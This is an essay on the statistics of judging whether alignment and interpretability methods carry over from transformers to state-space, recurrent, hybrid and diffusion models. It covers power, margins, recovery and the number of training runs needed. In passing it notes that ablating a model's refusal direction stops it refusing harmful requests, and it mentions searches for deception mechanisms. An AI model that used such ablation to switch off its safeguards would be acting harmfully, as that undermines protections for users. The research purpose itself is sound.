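# Drawing conclusions from null results when alignment methods seem not to carry over to new architectures

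## What a failed transfer can mean

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The overlapping field of interpretability studies the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour. Both developed around one neural network design, the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that researchers have developed and tested the field's methods "predominantly" on transformer language models. Other designs are now in use, and established methods sometimes seem not to work on them. Such an outcome is a null result, meaning that the experiment found no effect or difference distinguishable from chance. The new architecture may be the cause, but so may several more ordinary problems.

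### How the architectures move information between tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it passes a list of numbers, the activations, through a stack of layers. In most designs every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the stream h after layer ℓ of a transformer as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

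where h′ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. The MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds up their contributions in those proportions. The whole earlier text stays available, at a cost that grows with the square of its length.

A recurrent model instead has a fixed-size memory, called the state, which it updates at each token. Later tokens cannot use information that the state has not retained. RWKV is a modern example whose update rule derives from a simplified, linear form of attention. State-space models are similar but take their update equations from control engineering. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, the update depends on the current token, so the model can retain some inputs and discard others. Mamba also uses a short convolution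 to mix neighbouring tokens. Hybrid models interleave recurrent or state-space layers with attention layers.

Masked diffusion models produce text in a different order. They start from a sequence with blanks where the answer should go and fill in the blanks over several passes, many at a time. Each position can draw on text to its left and right. The network inside may well be a transformer.

Companies already sell or publish models of these newer kinds. In October 2026, Inception released Mercury 3, a diffusion language model, through its own API and three outside platforms. Its announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, names early customers in web browsing, tutoring and customer support. The announcement does not specify whether the model uses masked diffusion, and the benchmark scores are the company's own, as Constantin notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning,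 from August 2026, is a hybrid with 52 layers, which Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* describes as a mix of Mamba-2 state-space layers, some attention layers, and "expert" layers that send each token through a few of many small networks.

The largest case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Kimi blog, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier Kimi Linear. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* describes its main mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, as a compressed memory that the model updates at each token, much as Mamba does, while keeping the query, key and value scheme of transformers. K3 also modifies the residual sum, because Moonshot's researchers judged that a plain sum dilutes each layer's contribution in a model of this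 size. Many interpretability methods assume the plain sum, so K3 differs from the standard transformer in both its attention and its residual sum, two places that matter to these methods.

Lightning and K3 are both hybrids that contain attention. The early transfer experiments in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) covered Mamba and RWKV but excluded a hybrid, Striped Hyena 7B, because it has attention blocks. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on today's hybrids.

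### The techniques

A steering vector changes behaviour by changing activations. Researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in whether the answer shows some behaviour, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

They then add v, times a multiplier, to the residual stream while the model generates text. A negative multiplier should suppress the behaviour.

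A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Probing doesn't change the model. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it. The tuned lens shows how a prediction forms. For each layer, researchers train a small linear map that turns that layer's activations into a guess at the next token. The earlier logit lens skips the trained map and applies the model's own output step directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches one recognisable concept.

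Little in this list involves attention. Paulo and colleagues expected the tuned lens to carry over because, conceptually, it depends only on a type of residual block that transformers share with modern recurrent models. It did carry over to Mamba and RWKV, where, as on transformers, it predicted tokens better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth.

### Three operations that share the name "transfer"

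It helps to distinguish a technique, such as a method for finding a steering vector, from the artefact it produces in one model, such as the vector itself.

Someone might copy the artefact itself, adding a vector found in a transformer to the activations of a Mamba model. The two models' activations may differ in length, and even if they don't, training doesn't force the same direction to mean the same thing in both. Two transformers trained from different random seeds could fail this test too, so we can learn almost nothing about architecture from a failure.

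A researcher might instead repeat the same method in the new model, computing a new steering vector from the same prompts. Paulo and colleagues did this for seven behaviours. Steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b and at most 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less to steering than Llama 2 did for some behaviours, but its response was more consistent across layers.

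The remaining option is to adapt the recipe to the new architecture before rerunning it. The same team tried this with what they call state steering, in which they computed the difference of averages on the recurrent state and added it there, and it also worked. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects added together. They suggest this may be because changing the activations already alters the state. If the unchanged recipe had had no effect, state steering would still have been worth trying. A null result from an unchanged rerun is therefore evidence against the recipe as written, but much weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

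### Two null results from one experiment

Suppose a team has a steering method that makes a transformer less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's mistaken claim. The team tries it on a state-space model of similar size, testing each model on 200 prompts without steering and another 200 with it. Sycophantic answers fall from 60% to 46% in the transformer and from 60% to 54% in the state-space model. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) is 4 to 24 points for the transformer's 14-point drop and −4 to 16 points for the state-space model's 6-point drop.

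The second interval includes zero, so the team can report no detectable effect in the new model. The gap between the two models is 8 points, with an interval from −6 to 22, which also includes zero, so the team can equally report no detectable difference between the architectures. The 800 answers don't establish that steering fails on state-space models or that it works as well there as on transformers, though a careless reader could take them as proof of either.

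Finding a significant effect in one model but not in the other also doesn't show that the models differ, because that claim depends on the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects.

Researchers who assume that an effect is absent because they didn't detect it will abandon a technique that may work, while those who assume the same about a difference between architectures may rely on a safeguard that does nothing in the model they deploy.

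### Rival explanations of the null

The team's weak result on the state-space model could be due to too little data, a fault in the setup, an insensitive measure, too little adaptation of the method, differences between the models other than architecture, or a real limit of the architecture. More than one of these explanations can apply at once.

The interval is 20 points wide and includes 14 points, the transformer's entire effect, so the team clearly has too little data. They would need four times as many prompts to halve the interval's width.

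A setup fault is harder to see. The team's code might add the vector to a copy of the activations that the next layer never uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector that stops working "does not raise an error", so the code would run as usual. New architectures add to this risk because they often need different software. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning needs a separate Mamba path in vLLM, a program for running models, according to Kahawatungu. Code that a team wrote for transformers could easily add the vector at the wrong point.

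A transfer can also appear to fail because of how the team measures it. If the team records only which answer the model ranks first, steering could cut the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.95 to 0.70 on most prompts and barely change the score. Paulo and colleagues measured the probability itself, which registers such shifts, but they found very little movement on sycophancy in either Mamba or its transformer counterpart. If a test shows almost no effect in the transformer, it can't show that another architecture does worse. Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability studies treat the predicted next token as the sign of a behaviour. A diffusion model fills in several positions together, so it may need a different measure altogether.

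Perhaps the team kept the layer and the multiplier that had worked best in the transformer. If activations in the state-space model are several times larger, a vector of the same length changes them only slightly. Paulo and colleagues chose not to scale their vectors to a common length because they had seen that vectors of the same length had different effects in different models.

A failed transfer can also mean that the two models differ in more than architecture. The state-space model may have learned from different text or had less training as a chat assistant, so that its sycophancy has different causes. To limit such differences, Paulo and colleagues compared a matched pair of models, Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, which have different architectures but are similar in size and learned from the same collection, Slim Pajama. They then fine-tuned both on the same chat data.

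Even a matched pair can mislead. In early layers, the logit lens gave far worse predictions on Mamba than on RWKV. Paulo and colleagues traced this to the Mamba models' use of one matrix both to turn tokens into activations and to turn activations back into tokens. A transformer can do the same. Anyone who had compared only Mamba with a transformer that uses two matrices might have wrongly blamed the state-space layers.

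The remaining explanation is the architecture. The state-space model might compress the user's claim into its state long before the answer begins, and its update rule might then erase whatever the vector adds, at every layer and every strength. If no reasonable adaptation overcame this, the technique would be architecture-bound. Some methods have a more direct limit, such as those that inspect attention weights, which can't be used on a model without attention. For steering, theory offers little guidance so far. Barez and colleagues list how recurrent states store and update information as one of the questions that work on transformers has not addressed.

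### Absence of evidence

Medical statisticians have dealt with the same misreading for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when its result misses statistical significance, because the word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to find one. They cite a trial comparing octreotide with sclerotherapy for bleeding veins, which enrolled 100 patients although the reported sample-size calculation gave a target of 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, yet the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

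Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value because of the non-significant results from individual trials.

They advise asking for the size of the effect and its confidence interval instead of a P value alone. Alderson (2004) criticized the same habit nearly a decade later in an editorial that reused the title *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Altman and Bland (2004) replied in a letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, citing a trial in the same journal of an operation that had been reported as ineffective, even though the confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%.

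But the slogan is not a law of logic. A null result is evidence of absence to the extent that a real effect would probably have shown up. At the usual 5% significance level an experiment gives a null 95% of the time when there is no effect. When there is one, it gives a null with probability 1 − power, where power is the chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. So a null favours absence by a factor of

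R = 0.95 / (1 − power)

Altman and Bland report that the octreotide trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. R, the probability of a null result if the difference is absent divided by its probability if the difference is present, is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the null result is no evidence either way about that difference. At 80% power, R is 4.75, and a null result would move a reader from even odds to about 83% confidence that the difference is absent.

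How strongly a null result counts against an effect depends on the effect's size. The team's 200 prompts per condition give about 81% power to detect a true drop of 14 points, so R is 5. For a drop of 7 points, the power is about 29% and R is only 1.3. A null result can count only against an effect of at least some size, and researchers have to set the margin, the smallest size that matters in practice, before they see the data.

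Even the factor of 5 overstates the team's evidence for no effect, because it is based only on the result not being significant and ignores the estimate. The observed drop of 6 points is nearly midway between 0 and 14, and it is only about 1.8 times as probable if the true effect is zero as it is if the true effect is 14. Reporting the interval preserves this information.

The same reasoning applies to searches inside a model. Barez and colleagues consider researchers who look for a deception mechanism in a sparse autoencoder, or a similar simplified stand-in for the model, and find none. The stand-in may reproduce the model's outputs by other means, so the mechanism could still be present in the original. How strongly a failed search counts as evidence against the mechanism depends on how often such searches succeed when the mechanism is there, and nobody has a good estimate of that for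 deception.

The formula also assumes that the setup works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team's code never applies the vector, and that power is 80% when it does. A real effect would then produce a null with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.425, and R would drop from 4.75 to 2.2. Using more prompts could increase power, but even perfect power would raise R only to 3.3. To raise it further, the team has to reduce the 30% chance that the code fails.

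## Deciding in advance what would count as non-transfer

"Steering doesn't carry over to state-space models" is too vague to test, because a team that found a weak effect in one such model could call it a success or a failure. To test it, the team has to specify the models, the behaviour, the measure of that behaviour, the procedure and the transformer effect used as the reference. It also has to decide how small an effect would count as failure.

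The team with the sycophancy vector might test the claim that their procedure lowers the probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.20 in one particular transformer but by less than 0.05 in one particular state-space model. The procedure makes a steering vector from their 300 prompt pairs and adds it at whichever of eight layers works best on a separate set of prompts. The claim covers two models and one behaviour, so the team would need to test more models before extending it to a whole architecture.

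A claim of non-transfer should specify the transfer procedure, because a different procedure can reverse the result. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) copied artefacts between 11 transformers, using a linear map to translate vectors from one model's activations into another's. One artefact was a refusal direction, a steering vector that makes a model decline requests. When they trained the map only on grade-school maths problems, the translated vector had 2% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Training the map on ordinary questions raised this to 54%, and adding harmful and harmless instructions to those questions raised it to 102%. Researchers who tried only the maths problems would have reported a failure to transfer between models that correspond closely.

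One team fixed the layer, halfway through each model, before running any transfer experiments, but had to make an exception for Qwen2.5-72B. That model's own refusal vector had no effect at the halfway layer at any strength, but it produced refusals on every prompt at three-quarters of the depth. Teams that fix the layer in advance should also decide what they will do if that layer turns out to be wrong.

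The measure can also be misleading. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction from its activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, but every response became repetitive. Counting only refusals would have made this look like a success, so the claim should include some limit on broken output.

### Recovery

Researchers often express a transferred effect as a share of the reference effect, called recovery:

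recovery = (E_target − E₀) / (E_reference − E₀)

E is the measured level of the behaviour and E₀ is its level with no intervention. Armstrong and colleagues take their reference from the target model's own tool, so the numerator and denominator share one E₀. If the reference comes from a separate transformer, each model needs its own E₀. In the earlier sycophancy experiment, steering cut sycophantic answers by 6 points in the state-space model and 14 in the transformer, a recovery of 43%. Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios, allows for chance error in both numbers and gives a 95% interval of about −29% to 194%.

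The interval is wide partly because recovery divides by the reference effect. An error of 0.02 in the target's effect moves recovery by 10 percentage points if the reference effect is 0.20, but by 100 points if it is 0.02. When the reference effect's own interval includes zero, the data cannot bound the ratio.

Two small models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues show how recovery can mislead when the reference effect is small or negative. One of the tools scores candidate answers to exam questions by how correct they look to the model. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's own tool raised accuracy from 45% to 49%. A transferred tool that reached 52% would have a recovery of 175%, and one that reached 42% would have −75%, although with 500 questions chance alone easily moves a score by 2 points. Llama-3.2-1B's own tool lowered accuracy from 37% to 34%, so a transferred tool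 that raised it by 3 points would have a recovery of −100%. The researchers left both models out of the ARC average. They required a reference effect of at least 5 points for correctness and 30 for refusal, and for a sentiment probe they reported the difference in accuracy instead of recovery.

Even above those thresholds, the percentages need careful interpretation. Random vectors had an ARC recovery of −150%, but they probably did little more than reduce the models to guessing. The nine remaining models answered about 57% of the questions correctly without a tool and gained 22 points on average with their own. Guessing among four options would lower their accuracy by about 32 points, which is a recovery of roughly −145%.

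A team testing a new architecture shouldn't copy the exclusion rule unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know whether a borrowed tool matches the target's own, so they had reason to drop targets whose own tool fails. If the team wants to know whether the technique works on a state-space model at all, those targets are the failures it is looking for. The minimum should therefore apply only to the transformer reference.

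### Choosing the margin

The most direct way to set the margin is to ask what the technique is for. Steering a model to be less sycophantic makes its other answers somewhat worse, and a developer might decide that reducing sycophancy by less than 5 points doesn't justify that loss. This decision doesn't depend on how well steering works in a transformer.

Drug regulators often start from a known effect instead. When a good treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a company runs a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that its new drug isn't worse than the old one by more than a set amount. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two margins for these trials. M1 is the old drug's entire effect, and M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. Ruling out a loss as large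 as M1 shows that the new drug has some effect, but the trial must also rule out a loss as large as M2 to show that the effect is big enough.

For example, in earlier trials streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA cautiously took the lower figure as M1, the benefit it assumed streptokinase to have. It then required a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial ruled this out, and the FDA approved reteplase.

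Preserving half the effect is a convention, and the FDA concedes that it is partly for convenience, since a trial to show that a drug keeps 60% or more would often need too many patients. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, argued in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that regulators should require only M1, because choosing a share to preserve is subjective and often poorly understood. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still a draft, accepts a preserved share as a statistical safeguard but not as a clinical justification. If a drug has a large effect, losing a large part of it may still harm patients.

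I expect the same problem in alignment work, where half the effect of a strong safeguard may leave too many failures and half the effect of a weak one may be worthless. The practical margin is enough for a claim of non-transfer. Researchers need to specify what share of the original effect must be preserved only if they want to claim that the technique works about as well in the new architecture.

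The team can test for a preserved share without dividing, by subtracting the required share of the reference effect from the target's effect and checking whether the interval for the difference lies above zero. The European agency also uses this method. For the sycophancy experiment and a required share of one half, the difference is 6 − 7 = −1 point, with an interval from about −12 to 10. Because the interval includes zero, the team can't tell whether the state-space model keeps half of the effect.

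Measured recovery also depends on the unit. Suppose steering cuts sycophantic answers from 80% to 60% in a transformer and from 20% to 15% in a state-space model. Recovery is 25% in percentage points but 100% in proportional terms, because both models lost a quarter of their sycophantic answers. The FDA uses the same rates to warn that a margin in percentage points can mislead when the untreated rate changes. In its experience, ratios may vary less than differences across groups of patients with different underlying risks. Steering may behave differently, so the team should choose one scale beforehand and publish the raw rates as well.

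A non-inferiority trial without a placebo group has to assume that the old drug worked as well as it did in earlier trials. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-group trial, with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo, the best design scientifically. Alignment researchers can include an untreated group much more easily than drug companies can, because running a language model without steering takes little compute and denies nobody treatment. A team can therefore measure the effect of steering on both the transformer and the new architecture directly, using the same prompts, instead of taking the transformer's effect from an old paper.

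A team may still lack the computing budget to test the margin it wants. The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies against choosing an arbitrary margin just because it is achievable, and would rather they admit that a trial of feasible size can't settle the question. A team with only 200 prompts should make the same admission.

### Margins chosen after the data

A team that sets its margin after seeing the results can always pick one just above the interval's upper end and claim non-transfer. If the interval for the effect in the target runs from −0.04 to 0.10, the team can truthfully report that steering falls short of a margin of 0.11. But 0.11 is more than half of the transformer's 0.20, and the claim adds no information beyond the interval itself. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting margins after the fact because companies can hardly prove that the results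 didn't influence their choice.

The temptation to choose a criterion afterwards is greatest when a trial has failed to show something else. For example, a company fails to show that its drug is better than the old one, then asks regulators to accept the same data as proof that the drug is no worse. The European agency considers this switch rarely acceptable, partly because nobody set a suitable margin in advance and the trial's design may not suit the new question. The FDA also considers such an unplanned finding insufficient. An alignment team would be doing much the same if it set out to show that steering works on Mamba, got a null result and published it as evidence of non-transfer.

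Two sensible margins can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (*Response drift across frontier large language models*, 2026) asked 47 people to rate answers from ten language models against expert answers. Eight of the models scored close together, and the researchers tested all 28 pairs among them for equivalence. All 28 pairs passed with a margin of 5 points, which they describe as pre-specified, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points. They published both results, so a reader who thinks 5 points is too generous can see how the stricter margin changes the outcome.

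Some problems only become visible in the results. Armstrong and colleagues added their rule about repetitive output after the main run, and it removed Gemma-2-27B from one analysis. They disclosed this and reported average recovery with their better map both without the model (82%) and with it (75%), so readers can judge how much the late rule matters.

### Four verdicts

Suppose the transformer's effect is 0.20, the margin is 0.05, and the team decides that "transfers", without qualification, means the new model keeps at least half of the transformer's effect, or 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's effect then determines the verdict.

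| Verdict | Where the interval lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Entirely above 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Transfers partly | Entirely above 0.05, but not entirely above 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Does not transfer | Entirely below 0.05 | 0.012 to 0.048 |
| Undecided | Includes 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.10 |

Suppose the team measures an effect of 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. This is a null result, but the verdict is undecided because the interval includes 0.05 and extends to half of the transformer's effect.

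If the team collects more data and the estimate stays at 0.03 while the interval narrows to between 0.012 and 0.048, it can conclude that the technique does not transfer, because every effect size in the new interval is too small to matter. Narrowing the interval this much takes about 15 times as many prompts, if prompts are the only source of chance variation. The effect is now statistically significant, because the interval excludes zero, yet the result supports a verdict of non-transfer. The team's earlier null result did not support a verdict either way.

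If the true effect were exactly 0.05, the team would wrongly declare non-transfer 2.5% of the time under this rule. The rule uses only the upper end of the interval, so an interval from −0.15 to −0.08 would also count as non-transfer. In that case steering makes the model noticeably more sycophantic, so the team should report a reversal instead. A formal equivalence test uses both ends of the interval.

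A verdict of "transfers partly" can leave open whether the model keeps half of the transformer's effect. An interval from 0.07 to 0.14 establishes a worthwhile effect but doesn't settle that question, while an interval from 0.06 to 0.09 would also show that the model keeps less than half. Setting the upper line at 0.10 assumes that the transformer's effect is known exactly. If it isn't, the team should use the subtraction method for that line.

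None of this protects against a faulty experiment. In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hide a real effect, and the trial fails. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, careless work can produce a false success because it makes the two drugs look alike. Claims of non-transfer have a similar weakness. If the code never applied the vector, a team that tested enough prompts would still reach the verdict "does not transfer". The team therefore needs a positive control, a test of the same setup on an effect known to exist.

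### Significant in one model but not in the other

Suppose steering has a measured effect of 0.20 in the transformer and 0.10 in the state-space model, each with a standard error of 0.07. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The transformer's effect is 2.9 standard errors from zero (P ≈ 0.004), and the state-space model's is 1.4 (P ≈ 0.15). These results don't establish that steering works on one architecture and not on the other, even though only the transformer's effect is statistically significant.

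But the difference between the effects is only 0.10, and both estimates contribute error to it, so its standard error is

√(0.07² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.10

The difference is only about one standard error from zero. Its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so steering could even be somewhat stronger in the state-space model. The interval for that model alone, −0.04 to 0.24, includes the margin of 0.05, so that result is inconclusive too.

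The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern named the error in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. Gelman had already described it in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, after seeing it twice in a couple of weeks, in a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper. According to Vanhove's *Assessing differences of significance* (2014), both students and experienced researchers routinely make this error.

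Two estimates may not clearly differ even when their P values fall well to either side of the 5% threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a P value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would treat as very strong evidence. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

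The mistake is easy to make even when steering works equally well in both architectures. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 in both models, and each experiment again has a standard error of 0.07. Each experiment has about an 81% chance of reaching significance, so in roughly 30% of comparisons one model's effect will be significant and the other's won't. If the team tries five new architectures, all with that same true effect, there is about a 64% chance that steering will seem to fail in at least one of them.

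A method can also be weaker in a new architecture and still transfer. Suppose more precise experiments give 0.20 for the transformer, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23, and 0.12 for the state-space model, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.15. The difference is 0.08, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.12, so steering is clearly weaker in the state-space model. It still transfers partly, because the state-space model's whole interval lies above 0.05. The FDA describes the same outcome in drug trials, where a new drug can be shown to be worse than the old one and still meet the standard for non-inferiority.

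## How many prompts, training runs and models the test needs

A team can calculate before an experiment whether it will be large enough to settle the question. The calculation depends on power, the chance of detecting a true effect of a given size, where detecting it means getting a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It is a multiple of the standard error:

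minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance, and one in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true effect. For a test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

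### Prompts

Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers about half the time, and the team tests it on 100 prompts without steering and another 100 with steering. Each rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The effect of steering is the difference between the two rates, so its standard error is √(5² + 5²), about 7.1 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points. In the earlier transformer, steering cut sycophantic answers by 14 points, and a test of this size would detect that effect only about half the time.

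Comparing the effect across two architectures takes four conditions, because the team subtracts one model's effect from the other's. All four rates contribute error, which raises the standard error to 10 points and the minimum detectable difference to 28. If steering cut sycophancy by 20 points in the transformer and did nothing in the state-space model, the team would miss the difference almost half the time.

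The team needs about 785 prompts per condition to detect a 10-point difference between the two effects, and about 3,140 to detect a 5-point difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this.

The team can save some of that effort by using the same prompts in every condition. Some prompts draw a sycophantic answer from almost any model, and with separate sets of prompts one condition may get more of them by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which has variance

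Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to produce the behaviour in both conditions, and the variance of the difference then falls.

How much this helps depends on how the team measures the behaviour. A single sampled answer is partly random, and the randomness differs between conditions even when the prompt is the same. The table below assumes that the probability of a sycophantic answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and that the probabilities with and without steering have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. It also assumes that steering doesn't work best on the same prompts in both models.

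| Design, 100 prompts per condition | Minimum detectable effect in one model | Minimum detectable difference between two models' effects |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one answer each | 20 points | 28 points |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 18 points | 26 points |
| Same prompts, ten answers each | 10 points | 14 points |
| Same prompts, probability read from the model | 8 points | 11 points |

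Pairing alone gains little here, but pairing and measuring the probability directly cut the minimum detectable effect by more than half. The last row is possible only when the behaviour shows in a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. (A similar example in Miller's paper gives slightly larger effects, because it takes the variance of the paired difference in probabilities as 1/9, while his formula gives 1/12.)

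Lowering the sampling temperature, so that the model almost always gives its most probable answer, is a poor substitute for sampling more answers to each prompt. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being studied, and in one of his examples it triples the variance between prompts.

In a comparison of two architectures, nearly all the gain in precision comes from pairing steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt within each model. Sharing prompts across the two models adds precision only if steering works best on the same prompts in both. The team should still share them, because otherwise a difference between the prompt sets could look like a difference between architectures.

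These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the team writes 20 questions and paraphrases each one five times, the resulting 100 prompts may give little more information than the original 20. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy for paraphrases: resampling whole questions, with their paraphrases kept together, when calculating the interval.

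### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

However many prompts the team uses, it learns only about the checkpoint it tested. Retraining the same architecture on the same data with a new random seed changes the initial weights and usually the order of the data, and steering may work better or worse in the new checkpoint. The team's results therefore vary between answers to the same prompt, between prompts in a test, between checkpoints from different training runs, and between models of one broad type that differ in design, such as Mamba and Mamba-2.

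Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe two of these levels with a simple model. The score of one run is

score = μ + a + e

where μ is the average over all possible runs, a is the deviation of this particular run, and e is the error from testing it on a limited number of items. If a has variance σ² and e has variance v, the average score of n runs has variance (σ² + v)/n, provided that each run gets its own test items. More test items reduce v but leave σ² unchanged.

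The same formula applies to a steering effect. Suppose the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. With one run and 100 unpaired prompts per condition, the standard error is √(6² + 7.1²), or 9.3 points. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 per condition lowers it only to 6.0 points. Using five runs, each with 100 prompts per condition, lowers it to 4.1 points with a twentieth as many prompts in total.

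Confidence intervals that ignore the variation between runs are far too narrow. Knopov and Shvai simulated runs that varied a lot and calculated 95% intervals that accounted for the choice of test items but not the choice of runs. Only about 53% of these intervals contained the true difference between the two methods, and adding runs didn't help.

The variation between runs depends heavily on the task. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) reports 50 runs for each of nine combinations of image classifier and dataset. For one classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.13 points on one dataset and 0.69 points on another. Language models can vary more. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of BERT, an early transformer, with different pretraining seeds. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on a second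 and 6.1 on a third.

These figures describe accuracy. A steering effect may vary more or less than accuracy does, so the team has to measure the variation for its own technique. It should compute a new steering vector in each checkpoint instead of copying one from another checkpoint.

### Pseudo-replication

Pseudo-replication means treating repeated observations of one thing as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets. If they all come from one run, the researcher has one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends reducing each run to a single number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

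A team that tests one state-space checkpoint and one transformer checkpoint on 3,000 prompts can show that steering works better in one checkpoint than in the other, but it has only one observation of each architecture. Any difference might come from the architecture or from chance variation between the two training runs, and the team can't tell which from the 3,000 prompts. The matched pair that Paulo and colleagues used, Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, has the same limit, even though both models were trained on the same data.

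Several checkpoints saved during one training run can't replace separate runs, because they share a seed and much of their training. Generating answers with several sampling seeds can't either, because it only captures variation among answers from the same trained model.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 shared questions, treating the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed. This is right for ranking those six models. To generalize to an architecture, a researcher needs several of its checkpoints and has to treat them as a sample too. Common statistical software won't catch the mistake of treating them as fixed.

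### How many runs to train

Knopov and Shvai worked out how many runs a team needs to show that two training methods perform equally well. They measure performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which researchers also often use to score probes. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

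The team sets a margin δ and uses an equivalence test (TOST), which succeeds only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. If the methods are truly equal, an 80% chance of success requires

n ≥ 2(σ² + v)(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ²

runs of each method. The 2 is there because both methods contribute error. The second number in the brackets is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the interval can miss at either end, and each end gets half of the 20% chance of failure. Halving the margin multiplies the number of runs by four.

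Their main example came from an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image model to tell familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones. Knopov trained two models with each method. The average AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.708, a difference smaller than the 0.01 margin, but the equivalence test failed because the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. That is almost four times as wide as the range it had to fit inside, −0.01 to 0.01.

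The failed test provided very little evidence about the two methods. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.008, and in a simulation with that much variation, two identical methods passed only about 3% of the time. The formula gives 11 runs per method for 80% power, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. A margin of 0.02 would require about five runs per method, and a margin of 0.005 would require 45.

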